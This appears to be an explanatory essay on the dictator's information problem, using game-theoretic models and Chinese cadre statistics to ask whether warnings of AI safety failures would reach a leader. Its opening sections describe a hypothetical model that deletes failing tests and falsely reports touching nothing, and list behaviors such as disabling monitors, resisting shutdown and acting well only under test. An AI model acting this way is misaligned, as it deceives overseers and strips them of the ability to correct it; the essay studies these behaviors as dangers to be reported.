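# The dictator's information problem and upward reporting of AI safety failures

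## The problem and the reporting chain

The dictator's information problem is a ruler's difficulty in learning the truth from people who fear or depend on that ruler. Political scientists have mostly studied it in relation to public loyalty and economic statistics. It also matters for AI, because a government that directs the development of powerful models has to rely on its own people to report when a model misbehaves.

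A state AI program is a government-directed effort to build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), whether in the government's own laboratories or through companies. Suppose an engineer in such a program asks a model to repair some software. The model deletes a set of tests that the software kept failing, then reports that it fixed the fault and touched nothing else. The engineer happens to compare this report with a backup and sees that it is false. The incident has harmed nobody so far, but the country's leader would probably want to know that the program's best model hides what it does. The news can reach the leader only through several other people, each of whom can pass it on, withhold it or reword it.

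(The example is hypothetical twice over. The incident is made up, and China, the country that most of the research covers, has no publicly known centralized program to build frontier AI.)

Upward reporting matters because a leader who does not know of a danger cannot slow or stop the work. Chinese policy advisers are already considering emergency stops. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes a non-binding framework that two bodies under China's internet regulator released in September 2025. The framework covers loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, and its countermeasures include "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. Such controls only help if the person who can trigger them has heard that something is wrong.

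### Where the idea comes from

Having power over people does not show a ruler what they think. Wintrobe (1998), in *The Dictator's Dilemma*, illustrates this with the emperor Nero, who was proud of his lyre playing. Greek cities that held musical contests took to sending him every prize, and Nero concluded that only the Greeks really listened to music. He could not tell whether they admired him or were being prudent, since his power gave them reason to applaud either way. Wintrobe's dilemma is that the more a ruler threatens people, the less they dare to say anything displeasing, so the ruler knows less about what they think and has more reason to feel insecure.

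The economist Timur Kuran had named the subjects' side of this problem "preference falsification" in 1987. Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification* quotes his later book, which defines it as "the selection of a public preference that differs from one's private preference". When people say in public what they do not believe, a policy that most of them dislike can look popular.

Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?*, put the two ideas into a formal model, and its central formula is worth a moment. Let p be the chance, before anyone has spoken, that the ruler is popular. If the ruler is popular, the public always shows support. If the ruler is unpopular, the public shows support anyway with probability q, and q rises with repression. A ruler who sees a cheering crowd should then believe in his own popularity with probability

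p / (p + (1 − p)q).

If the ruler starts out 50% confident, cheering raises that confidence to 91% in a mild regime where q is 0.1, but only to 53% in a harsh one where q is 0.9. Cheering in the harsh regime carries almost no information, even though the crowd is just as loud.

The same arithmetic applies to a laboratory's report that its model is safe, though this is an inference, as Gehlbach and colleagues do not discuss AI. If laboratories with dangerous models send reassuring reports nine times in ten, a leader who initially thought the model equally likely to be safe or dangerous learns almost nothing from one.

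Gehlbach and colleagues accept only part of Wintrobe's conclusion. Repression also makes it easier to call out the security forces, so a very repressive ruler can survive by mobilizing them every time, without knowing whether it is necessary. Moderately repressive rulers may instead risk trusting public applause and sometimes lose power, as Romania's Nicolae Ceaușescu did in 1989. The very repressive ruler's strategy looks much less useful for AI. A leader who distrusts good news about a model can pause work that may be fine or continue work that may not be, and harsh management does not make a needless pause less damaging while rivals are still building.

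This theory also differs from the engineer's case, because Nero's audience hid an opinion and the engineer would be hiding a fact. *Juking the Stats?* (2014), a study of Chinese growth figures, covers the hiding of facts. A central government that judges local officials by performance targets often depends on those same officials for the data, and checking their figures independently is expensive. This is the version of the problem that applies to AI, in which subordinates inside the government know something the ruler does not and their careers depend on how that information looks.

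### How the party-state is layered

The Communist Party leads China and the government administers it, through two hierarchies that interlock down to small towns. According to the Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* (2025), party rank takes precedence over government rank at every level and in every institution. In January 2025, Xi Jinping headed the party as General Secretary. Its top bodies were the seven-member Politburo Standing Committee (the highest decision-making body), the 24-member Politburo and the larger Central Committee. The State Council, or cabinet, comprised 21 ministries, three ministerial-level commissions, the central bank and the audit office. Tsai (2026) points out in *Reshaping the State* that party regulations bind ordinary officials but place no limits on the supreme leader.

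A cadre is an official in this system whose career the party manages. *Cadre management and the Chinese Pressure System* puts their number at about 50 million. *Fast-track promotion*, by Tsai and Kou, sets out who manages whom. Cadres fall into ten ranks. The party's central Organization Department appoints those from deputy minister upward. Provincial party committees manage the bureau level, cities manage the division level, and counties manage section heads. Kostka and Yu (2015) call this the "one-level down" system, in which, for example, the province rather than Beijing picks a city's party secretary. So the superior who would receive a cadre's bad news is usually close to the people who decide that cadre's next post, and may have to explain the same news to the level above.

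Age also limits these officials' careers. Tsai and Kou calculate that, on average, a section head who reaches 40 can no longer become a deputy division head, and an official who reaches 58 can no longer become a deputy minister, though practice varies by region. An official who loses two or three years to an awkward incident may never make them up.

Cadre evaluation scores officials against targets set by the level above them. The Diplomat's *China's Secret Performance Targets* (2013) describes three grades of target. An official who misses a "priority target with veto power" may lose their job. Hard targets come next and largely determine whether careers succeed or fail, and ordinary targets matter least. Hard targets tend to be countable, and economic growth has been the most important of them, according to The Diplomat's *Changing Cadre Incentives* (2024).

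This three-grade picture may be dated. Wang (2018), in *Reassessing the Performance Evaluation System in the Xi Jinping Era*, argues that it no longer captures what evaluations contain or how cadres respond to them. The leadership is plainly still unhappy with the results. Between February and August 2026 the party ran a campaign against views of performance that breed vanity projects and hidden risks, and Xi called for better assessment systems, as Xinhua's *Xi stresses consolidating, expanding campaign on correct view of governance performance* (2026) records. Falsified figures were among the behavior that the campaign aimed at, according to Wei (2026), in *Just how far are China's local officials going in falsifying performance data?*

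AI could easily become part of this system. In *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, Johnson (2025) expects more prescriptive targets for computing power, model capability and the deployment of AI agents, alongside rules to keep the work "safe, reliable, and controllable". An evaluator can count chips and compare benchmark scores, but it is much less clear what number would show whether a model tells the truth about its own actions.

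### Six people, five hand-offs

A reporting chain is the series of people a warning must pass through. For a state AI program it would look roughly like this:

1. The engineer sees the behavior and holds the raw evidence.
2. The team lead knows the engineer and the deadline, and decides whether the finding is worth the laboratory head's time.
3. The laboratory head sees summaries from many teams and answers for the whole program's progress.
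4. The supervising ministry or commission sees what the laboratory sends, and has promised results of its own.
5. The leader's advisers decide what is worth a place in a crowded day.
6. The leader can order a halt.

Real reporting chains would be messier. The city government helped set up the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence in 2020, and the science and education ministries also back it, according to Johnson. A warning from such a laboratory could go to any of the three sponsors, and each might assume that another was dealing with it.

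Small losses at each step compound. If a warning must pass through five hand-offs and each succeeds 90% of the time, it reaches the leader 59% of the time. If each succeeds 80% of the time, the figure falls to 33%. This calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that a single engineer reports through a single route. In practice, several people may notice the same problem, which improves the chance that a warning gets through. But they may also share the same reason for keeping quiet, in which case extra witnesses add little.

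*Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) models a ruler who chooses how competent an adviser to appoint. A highly competent adviser can tell when the ruler is vulnerable, and therefore when betrayal would be worthwhile. A ruler with a record of repression has more to lose from a fall, and so prefers advisers who are bad at judging this, because they stay loyal. The ruler ends up in what Egorov and Sonin call an "informational bubble" through a series of rational choices. The theory concerns political survival, and a ruler might still hire excellent engineers, but their findings would have to get past the advisers.

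Warnings can fail along this chain in four ways. The problem may go unnoticed because the engineer never opens the backup. The warning may go unsent because the engineer or someone higher up decides that speaking is not worth the risk. It may arrive late, for example because a laboratory head holds it until after a product launch or a party congress. Or it may be softened before it reaches the top.

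Softening is the hardest of these to catch because it can keep the leader from learning what happened without anyone writing a false sentence. For example, an engineer writes that the model deleted tests and lied about it. The team lead writes that the model gave an inaccurate account of its edits. The laboratory head's monthly report mentions a reliability issue that staff are fixing, and the ministry's summary lists reliability work as on schedule.

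The remedies also differ. A rule that protects engineers from punishment may lead them to report warnings they would otherwise withhold, but it doesn't uncover problems that nobody looked for.

### What would count as alarming

An AI safety failure is model behavior that the developers did not intend and that shows a risk of serious harm, whether or not harm has followed. The clearest examples are behaviors that weaken people's ability to correct the model, such as concealing its actions, switching off or working around its monitoring software, resisting shutdown, gaining unauthorized access to systems, or behaving well only when it detects a test.

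Almost all of these behaviors seem at first to have an ordinary explanation. A model that says it changed nothing may have lost track of a long task. A model told to make a program run faster may have disabled a monitor as a side effect. The behavior might appear once in several thousand runs and not recur when the team lead asks to see it. If it appears only in a contrived test, someone will reasonably object that the test caused it. Staff can also train the model until the symptom disappears, without knowing whether they have removed the tendency or only its visible form.

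Ambiguous findings would be hard to judge even in a very open laboratory, and many reports of danger will be false alarms. Fear gives people a motive to choose the mundane explanation every time. An official who buries an uncertain finding can also say afterwards, perhaps truthfully, that it looked like a bug. People outside the reporting chain eventually notice a failing bridge or an outbreak of disease. However, a near miss (a failure that could have caused serious harm but did not) may leave no trace beyond a log file that only a handful of people can open.

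### Who builds frontier AI in China

Companies build most of China's AI. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* discusses models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, MiniMax and ByteDance, and *Red Lines* (2026), an American assessment of the security risks, counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable systems. Yu (2026), in *China's Approach to AI*, sums up the arrangement with an official slogan that the government builds the stage and enterprises put on the show. The state plans the electricity, data centers, chips and training of researchers, and firms compete using these resources.

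This stage is expensive, which gives the state leverage. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint investigation with the House's committee on the Chinese Communist Party, found that leading developers were running heavy losses, supported by state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidized computing power.

State laboratories also take part. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab has published a plan for managing frontier risks, together with test results. The Chinese Academy of Sciences opened a center for general AI software in 2024. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) finds that top state-funded institutes are also working outside the main commercial approach, exploring alternatives to large models as routes to artificial general intelligence, or AGI (AI that matches people across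 most mental tasks).

Johnson reads all this as a single state-directed project with AGI as its goal. His evidence for the goal is good, since party and government documents have moved from hinting at general AI to naming it, but he has weaker evidence for a single project. In the documents he cites, the state sets directions and milestones and provides money and computing power, but leaves firms such as Alibaba and ByteDance to produce the breakthroughs. This is substantial steering, but it does not amount to one organization with a chain of command from engineers to Xi.

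A centralized program is therefore hypothetical. It is plausible, given how much the state already owns, but nobody can yet observe how its engineers report. Claims about what they would do have to be inferred from how Chinese officials report in other fields and how AI companies handle failures today.

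## Why subordinates withhold bad news

An official may hide a danger without wishing harm on anyone, simply because reporting it is a bad bet. Imagine an inspector at a state-owned dam who finds water seeping through the wall in an unusual place. It is probably harmless, but there is perhaps one chance in ten that the wall is failing. If the inspector reports the seepage, the dam's director will have to lower the reservoir, miss the year's electricity target and explain why. (The inspector is made up, and so are the numbers below.)

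### The reporting decision

Six quantities matter to the inspector:

- q, the chance that the danger is real (unrelated to the q in the formula for cheering crowds)
- b, the reward if the warning proves right
- h, the chance that, if the danger is real, someone later finds out that the inspector knew
- d, the punishment in that case
- c, the penalty for a false alarm
- k, the cost of bringing bad news at all, which the inspector pays whether or not the danger is real

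An inspector who reports pays k for certain, gains b with probability q and loses c with probability 1 − q. Reporting is therefore worth q·b − (1 − q)·c − k. Silence costs nothing if the wall is sound. If the wall is failing, the inspector suffers d with probability h, so silence is worth −q·h·d. Reporting is the better choice when

q·b + q·h·d > (1 − q)·c + k.

Suppose that q = 0.1, b = 2, d = 20, c = 1 and k = 1. The inspector then reports only if the probability of exposure, h, is above 0.85, even though the penalty for hiding a real danger is twenty times the penalty for raising a false alarm. At h = 0.5, the left side is 1.2 and the right side is 1.9, so the inspector keeps quiet. At h = 0.9, the left side rises to 2.0, which is just enough for the inspector to report.

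The threat has so little force because q multiplies everything on the left, and q is small. The inspector pays k every time.

The same inequality also gives the lowest q at which the inspector will speak:

q > (c + k) / (b + c + h·d).

That threshold is about 15% when h is 0.5 and 9.5% when h is 0.9. A ruler with a city downstream would want to hear about a 1% chance of disaster. But the size of the disaster can affect the inequality only through d, which has a ceiling because an official can lose a career (or a life) only once. So as the possible disaster gets bigger, the ruler wants to hear about ever smaller chances of it, while the inspector's threshold eventually stops falling.

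Two of the quantities depend heavily on where the subordinate works. The chance of exposure, h, is low when a danger takes years to show itself or never does. McEntire (2025), in *Dysmemic Pressure*, argues that misleading reports survive longer in strategic planning and in research and development than on trading desks, where reality corrects people quickly. The cost of bringing bad news, k, is largely up to the immediate superior. McEntire expects more distortion when the person who receives the information also evaluates the person who provides it, and this is a fair description of China's one-level-down system. (McEntire combines older theories and illustrates them with corporate and NASA failures, which is weaker than testing them.)

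### What the inequality leaves out

Some people would report bad news even when it leaves them worse off, because they could not live with hiding it. Economists usually model conscience as a penalty for lying, as in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*. In one version, from the MIT course notes *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024), the penalty grows with the distance between the message and the truth. A strong enough conscience would certainly lead the inspector to report, since at h = 0.5 the gap is only 0.7. However, saying nothing is not lying, so someone who would never falsify an inspection report might still leave the seepage out or mention it only deep in the report.

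Professional pride can lead a subordinate to report bad news or to withhold it. An inspector who takes pride in good judgement wants to catch a failing reservoir wall, but also dreads emptying the reservoir over a harmless damp patch.

Group pressure is harder to add, because it changes what people believe as well as what they say. Bénabou's *Groupthink* models people who prefer to feel hopeful about the future and can choose how to interpret bad news. In the model, denial is contagious when one person's denial makes others worse off. If the inspector's colleagues act as though the wall were sound, the inspector's own prospects get worse and become more painful to face. The inspector may come to sincerely believe that q is 0.02. Rewards and punishments for honesty would then do little, since the inspector would already be reporting honestly.

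### Losses along the chain

Everyone who receives the warning faces some version of the inspector's decision. If a warning must pass through five hand-offs, each with an 80% chance of success, it arrives about a third of the time. Adding a second, independent chain raises the chance that at least one warning arrives to 55%, because both chains fail 45% of the time (0.67 × 0.67).

Second chains are rarely that independent. If two inspectors report through different supervisors and directors but to the same ministry, which briefs the same advisers, their warnings share the last two hand-offs, and the chance that the ruler hears anything falls to 49%. A shared reason for caution can lower that chance much further. If a tense political year cuts the success rate of every hand-off to 60%, a single chain delivers 8% of warnings and two otherwise separate chains deliver 15%. The second chain still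 helps, but most warnings are lost in a year when the ruler might most need them.

The multiplication also treats each person as deciding alone, but people anticipate what those above them will do. *Hierarchical Bayesian Persuasion* (Mahzoon, 2022) models a chain in which each intermediary can pass on less information than they received but never more. Mahzoon proves that any outcome can also arise when only the first sender, at the bottom of the chain, withholds information. In that case, everyone above passes on all they receive, because the first sender has already removed whatever they would have removed. An investigation might therefore find that no one above the first sender blocked the warning.

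In the simplest version, with two possible states of the world and two possible decisions, the ruler learns nothing from the chain if even one person in it would reveal nothing when speaking to the ruler directly, or if two people in it want sharply opposed things. Multiplying 0.8 by itself then overestimates how much information reaches the ruler, because one of the factors is zero.

In Mahzoon's model, the right person in the last position can also make the whole chain more informative. People lower down must write messages that those above them will be willing to pass on, so if the last adviser would rather tell the ruler nothing than pass on a half-truth, the others have to offer more than a half-truth. It is doubtful that this would work in practice, because Mahzoon assumes that people commit in advance to what they will reveal, and Wolitzky remarks that this assumption is often inappropriate.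 Mahzoon notes that in earlier models without such commitments, adding intermediaries never improved the ruler's information (at least when nobody randomizes).

### How reports become vague

Besides reporting the problem or keeping quiet, the inspector can write something vague. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) provides the standard theory of vague reports. It studies "cheap talk", meaning messages that can be sent without effort or penalty and that the receiver cannot check.

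Suppose the dam's true condition is a number from 0 (failing) to 1 (perfect), with every value equally likely. The ruler wants an accurate estimate. The inspector wants the ruler's estimate to be 0.1 higher than the truth, and the ruler knows this. If the ruler believed exact figures, the inspector would add 0.1 to each one. The ruler would learn to subtract 0.1, the inspector would add more, and so on. The ruler therefore can't rely on exact figures, though a less precise report can still be credible.

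Wolitzky works out the condition for this case, which allows two credible messages when the bias is 0.1. The inspector says "bad" if the dam's true condition is below 0.3 and "good" if it is above. The ruler then estimates 0.15 after "bad" and 0.65 after "good", the midpoints of the two ranges. An inspector whose dam is at exactly 0.3 would like the ruler to believe 0.4. Both estimates miss this by 0.25, so the inspector has no reason to prefer either word. An inspector with a worse dam prefers to say "bad", because "good" would exaggerate more than even a biased inspector wants.

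Smaller disagreements allow more precise reports. If the bias is 0.05, the inspector can use three categories, with boundaries at about 0.13 and 0.47. If it is 0.25 or more, no message is credible, so the ruler rationally ignores the inspector's reports. Theorists call this babbling.

The categories also differ in size. "Bad" covers less than a third of the scale, while "good" covers everything from a rather worrying dam to a flawless one. The ruler therefore learns less from a reassuring report than from an alarming one, even if nobody is lying. Still, a coarse report is much better than none. When the subordinate has only two words to choose from, the report removes 63% of the ruler's uncertainty, measured as variance.

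In Crawford and Sobel's model, the ruler knows exactly how biased the inspector is and corrects for it, so on average the reports don't mislead the ruler. Both would prefer a more precise report, but the inspector has no way to make one believable. A real ruler who forgets to correct for the bias does worse than the theory predicts.

Asking a different question can get more information out of a biased subordinate. Wolitzky describes a seller with two goods who will say anything to make a sale. The buyer learns nothing from the seller's praise but can believe a statement about which good is better, because the seller does not care which one the buyer takes. This comparison raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. By analogy, a ruler who learns nothing by asking whether a dam is safe may learn something by asking which of two dams is in worse shape. Wolitzky warns that such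 equilibria may be fragile, because even a slight preference between the goods could determine what the seller says.

A ruler can also ask two inspectors. If both know the dam's exact condition, and the ruler responds to any disagreement with a decision that both would hate, telling the truth becomes an equilibrium. Wolitzky admits that this setup is not very realistic. Inspectors who can talk to each other beforehand can also agree on the same lie.

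All this concerns claims that the ruler cannot check. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes this setting from models of verifiable evidence, in which people can withhold information but cannot falsify it. Photographs of the seepage would be verifiable evidence. As a warning moves up the hierarchy, it tends to lose its photographs and become a sentence in a summary, so the ruler may get only a claim that cannot be checked, even when the inspector has evidence.

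### Agreeing with the boss

In Crawford and Sobel's model, subordinates distort their reports because they and the ruler want different decisions. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, shows that subordinates may tell a boss what the boss already believes even when they do not care what the boss decides.

Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* explains the model. A boss wants an employee to work hard at estimating something, but cannot see how hard the employee works and will never learn the right answer. The boss does have a rough guess, and a careful estimate will usually land closer to it than a careless one, so the boss rewards estimates that are close to the guess. The employee then has a reason to find out what the boss thinks and move the estimate toward it.

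In Prendergast's model, the boss doesn't enjoy flattery and would much rather have the employee's honest estimate. The employee conforms only because the firm tries to reward effort. Prendergast concludes that a firm may do better to drop performance pay altogether and accept less effort in return for more honesty.

This matters for the inspector because the inequality applies the false-alarm penalty with probability 1 − q, which assumes that the truth always comes out, and often it doesn't. If the director quietly reinforces the wall, nobody will ever know whether it would have failed. The warning then counts as a false alarm whenever the director thinks it was one. A director who has been telling the province that the dam is sound most needs the warning, but will think it was false nearly every time.

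Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, dispute the trade-off between effort and honesty. They show that a well-designed contract can secure both in full, so conformity is not inevitable even in theory. But such a contract requires a superior who can set the terms in advance and keep to them, and a cadre whose next post depends on a committee's judgement is unlikely to have such a superior.

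Overcoming Bias also objects that if Prendergast were right, bosses would hide their opinions until the last moment so that employees could not copy them. Bosses with yes-men around them typically make their views very clear. It suggests that these bosses have bosses too, who judge them partly by whether their subordinates agree with them. A director whose own inspectors contradict him looks incompetent to the province. This explanation is speculative, but it fits a long hierarchy better than Prendergast's model of a two-person firm does.

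Promotion contests may make matters worse. In *Yes Men in Tournaments*, Nyman and Cummins (2013) find that competition between employees can itself turn them into yes-men, who make investment decisions that agree too much with preconceived notions. The model was built for firms, but the result is relevant to Chinese cadres, who compete for a shrinking number of posts at each rank while their age counts against them.

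### Rulers who choose loyal advisers

The discussion so far has taken the ruler's subordinates as given, but real rulers choose the people closest to them, and they often choose badly. Egorov and Sonin's explanation, first set out in "Dictators and Their Viziers" (2011), is that a competent adviser also knows when to change sides. Gehlbach describes the paper as the first model of the trade-off between loyalty and competence in autocracies. In *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), one of the two co-authors calls it a "toy model" that gives a rough idea of how things work but is no use for precise forecasts. Zakharov later studied the same problem in *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (2016), focusing on what subordinates could expect elsewhere.

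Egorov and Sonin's more recent model, the one behind the "informational bubble", puts a price on betrayal. The ruler is vulnerable to a rival with probability v. An adviser sees a sign of whether this is so, and the sign is accurate with probability θ, which runs from 0.5 (a coin toss) to 1 (certainty). A loyal adviser earns a wage w. An adviser who lies suffers a punishment π if the ruler survives, and receives a reward R from the rival if the ruler falls. An adviser who sees a sign of danger will assure the ruler that all is well if

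R > w + [(1 − v)(1 − θ) / (vθ)] · (w + π).

With v = 0.5, w = 1 and π = 9, a rival has to offer more than about 7.7 to make the adviser lie if the adviser's information is right 60% of the time, but only about 2.1 if it is right 90% of the time. The rival can offer less in the second case because the adviser is nearly sure that the ruler is about to fall and will be unable to punish the lie.

Repression makes the ruler's choice of advisers worse over time. In the model, a ruler who has executed a defeated rival gets a permanent reputation, and the next winner will execute that ruler in turn. Holding on to power can become a matter of life and death, as Kellogg Insight's *How Autocracies Unravel* puts it. Such a ruler prefers duller advisers, which makes a fatal mistake more likely.

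Rulers who spare their rivals have less to fear and can risk appointing cleverer advisers. Egorov and Sonin point to nineteenth-century Mexico, where 17 of 54 leaders held office more than once, so leaders could evidently survive losing it. But this pattern is possible only under certain conditions, whereas one in which every winner represses rivals is always possible, because rulers who expect no mercy if they lose power have no reason to spare anyone else.

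A council is better for the ruler than a single adviser. If two advisers have independent information and the ruler takes precautions only when both report danger, either can prevent precautions by hiding danger. But an adviser who considers lying can't be sure that the ruler is in danger, or what the other adviser has seen and will say. Egorov and Sonin calculate that each adviser therefore needs a larger bribe to betray the ruler, which lets the ruler hire more competent people. Higher stakes still lead the ruler to choose less competent advisers.

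It is unclear how much of this applies to a leaking dam, because these advisers hide the ruler's political weakness in return for a rival's money, and no rival is paying the dam inspector. Egorov and Sonin argue that advisers whom a ruler picked for their dullness will also give poor advice when betrayal is not an option. They attribute Nicholas II's entry into the First World War and Putin's attack on Ukraine to this kind of failure rather than to treason. But this argument is not part of their formal model. It requires the further assumption that people who are bad at reading political threats are also bad at judging everything else, or at least at recognizing when an expert below them is right. That seems plausible, but a ruler could in principle find an adviser who is bad at reading political threats and excellent at judging dams.

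Egorov and Sonin (2026) write in their survey of the field, *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, that dictators end up in an informational vacuum "almost as a rule". There are exceptions, such as Francisco Franco's appointment of technocrats between 1957 and 1959, though Egorov and Sonin observe that repression in Spain had dropped sharply before then.

### Does harsher punishment produce honesty?

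A ruler who discovers a cover-up will probably want to punish the next one more severely, and there is some theoretical support for doing so. In Egorov and Sonin's formula, a larger punishment (π) raises the amount a rival must offer an adviser to betray the ruler. But the increase is smaller for advisers who are right more often, so the threat is least effective against those who know most. If the punishment doubles from 9 to 18, the required offer rises from 7.7 to 13.7 for an adviser who is right 60% of the time, but only from 2.1 to 3.1 for one who is right 90% of the time. It does not change for an adviser who is always right.

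The inspector's decision shows a more ordinary difficulty. Start from the case in which exposure is as likely as not and the inspector keeps quiet:

| Change | Left side | Right side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 1.9 | Silence |
| d doubles to 40 | 2.2 | 1.9 | Report |
| d doubles, and c and k rise by a fifth | 2.2 | 2.3 | Silence |
| d doubles, and h halves to 0.25 | 1.2 | 1.9 | Silence |
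| Only k changes, falling to 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.1 | Report |

Doubling the punishment for silence works if nothing else changes. But each unit of d adds only 0.05 to the left side, because the inspector suffers the punishment only if the danger is real and someone finds out, while each unit of k adds 1 to the right side. A rise of just 16% in both the burden of bringing bad news and the penalty for a false alarm cancels out the doubling.

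Harsh punishment for concealment is likely to make reporting riskier for the inspector, because the same rule applies to the director who receives the report. The director can plead ignorance until the inspector's memo arrives, but then has to act on it or risk being punished for a cover-up. So the more severely the ruler punishes concealment, the less the director wants to receive anything in writing, and the director controls how inspectors who write memos are treated. False alarms may also become more dangerous if a frightened director suspects that the inspector is building a case against him.

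Harsher punishment for silence also gives people a stronger reason to destroy evidence. If the punishment doubles but the inspector destroys the photographs and halves the chance of exposure, the expected punishment for silence is unchanged. Harsh punishment encourages people to report promptly, but it can make a late report almost impossible, because an inspector who noticed the seepage in March and has second thoughts in June must explain the three-month delay. If the leak is slow, reporting it in June might still save the dam.

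A ruler who becomes harsher about everything can discourage reporting. For the inspector who faced a 90% chance of exposure, the reasons to report outweighed the reasons to keep quiet by 2.0 to 1.9. Doubling d, c and k together makes the two sides equal at 3.8. Tripling them raises the reasons to report to 5.6 and the reasons to keep quiet to 5.7, so the inspector no longer reports.

A ruler may not be able to rely on a few brave people to keep speaking up. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship (2025)* simulates 100,000 people under an authority that adjusts its punishments for dissent over time. The boldest keep speaking at first, and punishing them is a considerable burden on the authority, but they gradually fall silent as punishments and surveillance increase. The simulation is about political dissent, so it is only loosely relevant to technical warnings, but a rising penalty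 for unwelcome speech is much the same as a rising k.

Harsher punishment therefore produces honesty only under fairly narrow conditions. The ruler has to punish concealment without frightening people who raise false alarms, and has to keep the chance of exposure high, for instance through sources that the officials do not control. Making it safer to bring bad news would be much more efficient. In the table, the inspector reports when k is cut to 0.2, even though the punishments stay the same. But the dam's director mostly controls k, and the ruler hears about the director's behavior through the same reporting chain.

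## Promotion targets and falsified figures

A cadre with a numerical target has to report a figure at the end of the year and can't keep quiet as the dam inspector could. Everyone in the office knows beforehand which figure would help the cadre's chances of promotion.

### How a target produces a false number

Suppose a province tells one of its cities to grow by 8% this year, and in November the city's party secretary learns that growth will be about 7.6%. Raising actual growth by 0.4 points would take new factories or roads, which nobody can build in six weeks. Raising the reported figure is easier, because GDP is an estimate and the statisticians who produce it work under the city government. The secretary asks them to revisit their estimate for the service sector, and they raise it enough to reach the 8% target.

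The province depends on the city for this figure, and checking it would be expensive. The province may also prefer not to check, because Beijing will judge it by its own growth rate, which depends on what its cities report. The political scientist Jeremy Wallace points out in *Juking the Stats?* that the provinces' GDP figures consistently add up to more than the official national figure.

Adding 0.4 points to reported growth does little for a city far below its target, but it allows a city that narrowly missed its target to meet it. So if officials falsify figures to meet targets, reported growth should often land on the target or just above it, and rarely just below. Wallace describes this pattern among the provinces in an article for the political science site Good Authority, but acknowledges that real improvements could also explain it. Economists call such clustering "bunching". Gong,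 Shen and Chen (2025), in *Target-based GDP manipulation*, use it to detect and measure false reporting by prefectures, the tier below the provinces.

The city also has to keep inflating its figures. If its economy grows by 7.6% again but it reports its true GDP, growth will look like 7.2%, because the previous year's figure was too high. Wallace notes that in the mid-2010s some local officials blamed their poor growth rates on figures inflated in earlier years. One county government had claimed 2.27 times the revenue it actually collected.

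### Growth and electricity

Li Keqiang governed Liaoning province before he became China's premier. According to an American embassy cable from March 2007, he called GDP figures "man-made" and instead judged the province's economy by electricity use, rail cargo and bank loans. Railways charge by weight and banks charge interest, so they have a reason to keep accurate records.

Wallace built a test on the same idea. Electricity use and GDP normally grow together, but only GDP makes headlines and helps officials' careers. If the gap between the two growth rates widens when a career is at stake, falsification is a likely reason. *Juking the Stats?* compares the two rates in 30 provinces from 2000 to 2009. Reported GDP growth was about one percentage point higher relative to electricity growth in years when the party secretary or governor changed than in other years. In quarterly figures for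 2001 to 2008, the difference was 1.2 to 1.6 points. A difference of that size is enough to make a middling province that reports 10% growth look like one of the best.

The annual result is rather weak, since three of the four estimates miss the usual 5% threshold for significance. Real growth could also be the cause. A leader hoping for promotion might spend heavily on services, which use little electricity, and GDP would then grow faster than electricity use without any falsification. Wallace controls for the size of the service sector and the growth of construction, and the effect remains. Outsiders can also see only when a leader changed, not when the leader heard about the move, and the figures do not show whether the outgoing or the incoming leader inflated them.

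Even electricity figures are not fully reliable. Around 2000, a policy of closing small coal mines for safety reasons led to under-reporting of coal use, and the electricity series jumped when statisticians corrected for it in 2002.

### Who is fooled

A false figure does not necessarily fool the ruler, who may know that it is false or may even have ordered it.

Satellite measurements of night lights provide the widest evidence of false growth figures, but they cannot be used to distinguish these cases. A country's brightness at night tends to rise with economic activity. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, finds that autocracies report more GDP growth than democracies do for the same increase in light. The difference implies that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35%, so a country whose economy grew by 4% would report about 5.4%.

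An autocracy might honestly report more GDP for the same amount of light, for example because it has different industries. Martinez's earlier draft (2017), *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?*, checks economic structure, statistical capacity, urbanization and electrification, and finds that none of them explains the gap. The gap also widens when governments have more reason to cheat, such as in years of low growth and before elections. In an interview with the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy, Martinez says that autocracies mostly exaggerate public investment and government consumption, which outsiders cannot check, and avoid inflating trade figures, which can be verified.

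This is good evidence that autocracies publish false figures, but weaker evidence for the dictator's information problem, because a government could publish inflated growth figures to impress its citizens while keeping more accurate ones for itself. In its summary of the research, the Becker Friedman Institute mentions an extreme case in which the Soviet state executed the civil servants in charge of the 1937 census because it disliked their findings. The unwelcome figures did reach the top in that case, but the executions presumably discouraged later statisticians from reporting such findings.

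Rulers may also choose not to look, as Wallace argues in *Seeking Truth and Hiding Facts* (2022). After Mao, Beijing judged local governments mainly by a few numbers, especially growth and revenue, and left officials fairly free in how they reached them. Thornton's review suggests that the book's most controversial claim is that Beijing deliberately saw much less than it could have. Looking away let local officials try capitalist methods without Beijing having to endorse them. It also let pollution, debt and corruption build up, because nobody at the top was counting them.

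If Wallace is right, honest subordinates would not have been enough, because their leaders did not want to hear some of what they knew, however it was reported. A leader in a race to build powerful AI could have similar reasons to prefer a monthly score to a full account of what the models are doing.

### Connections between officials

Personal connections seem to reduce falsification in some cases and encourage it in others. *Informal Institutions and Authoritarian Information Systems* (Jiang and Wallace, 2017) estimates a "plausible" growth rate for each Chinese city using random forests, a method that combines the predictions of many decision trees, and subtracts it from the official rate. Over-reporting is milder in cities where higher-level leaders have strong informal networks. Jiang and Wallace argue that these networks give the leaders another way to find out how a city is doing,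 which makes false figures less useful. The result depends on how good the estimate of plausible growth is, though it holds under other measures of falsification.

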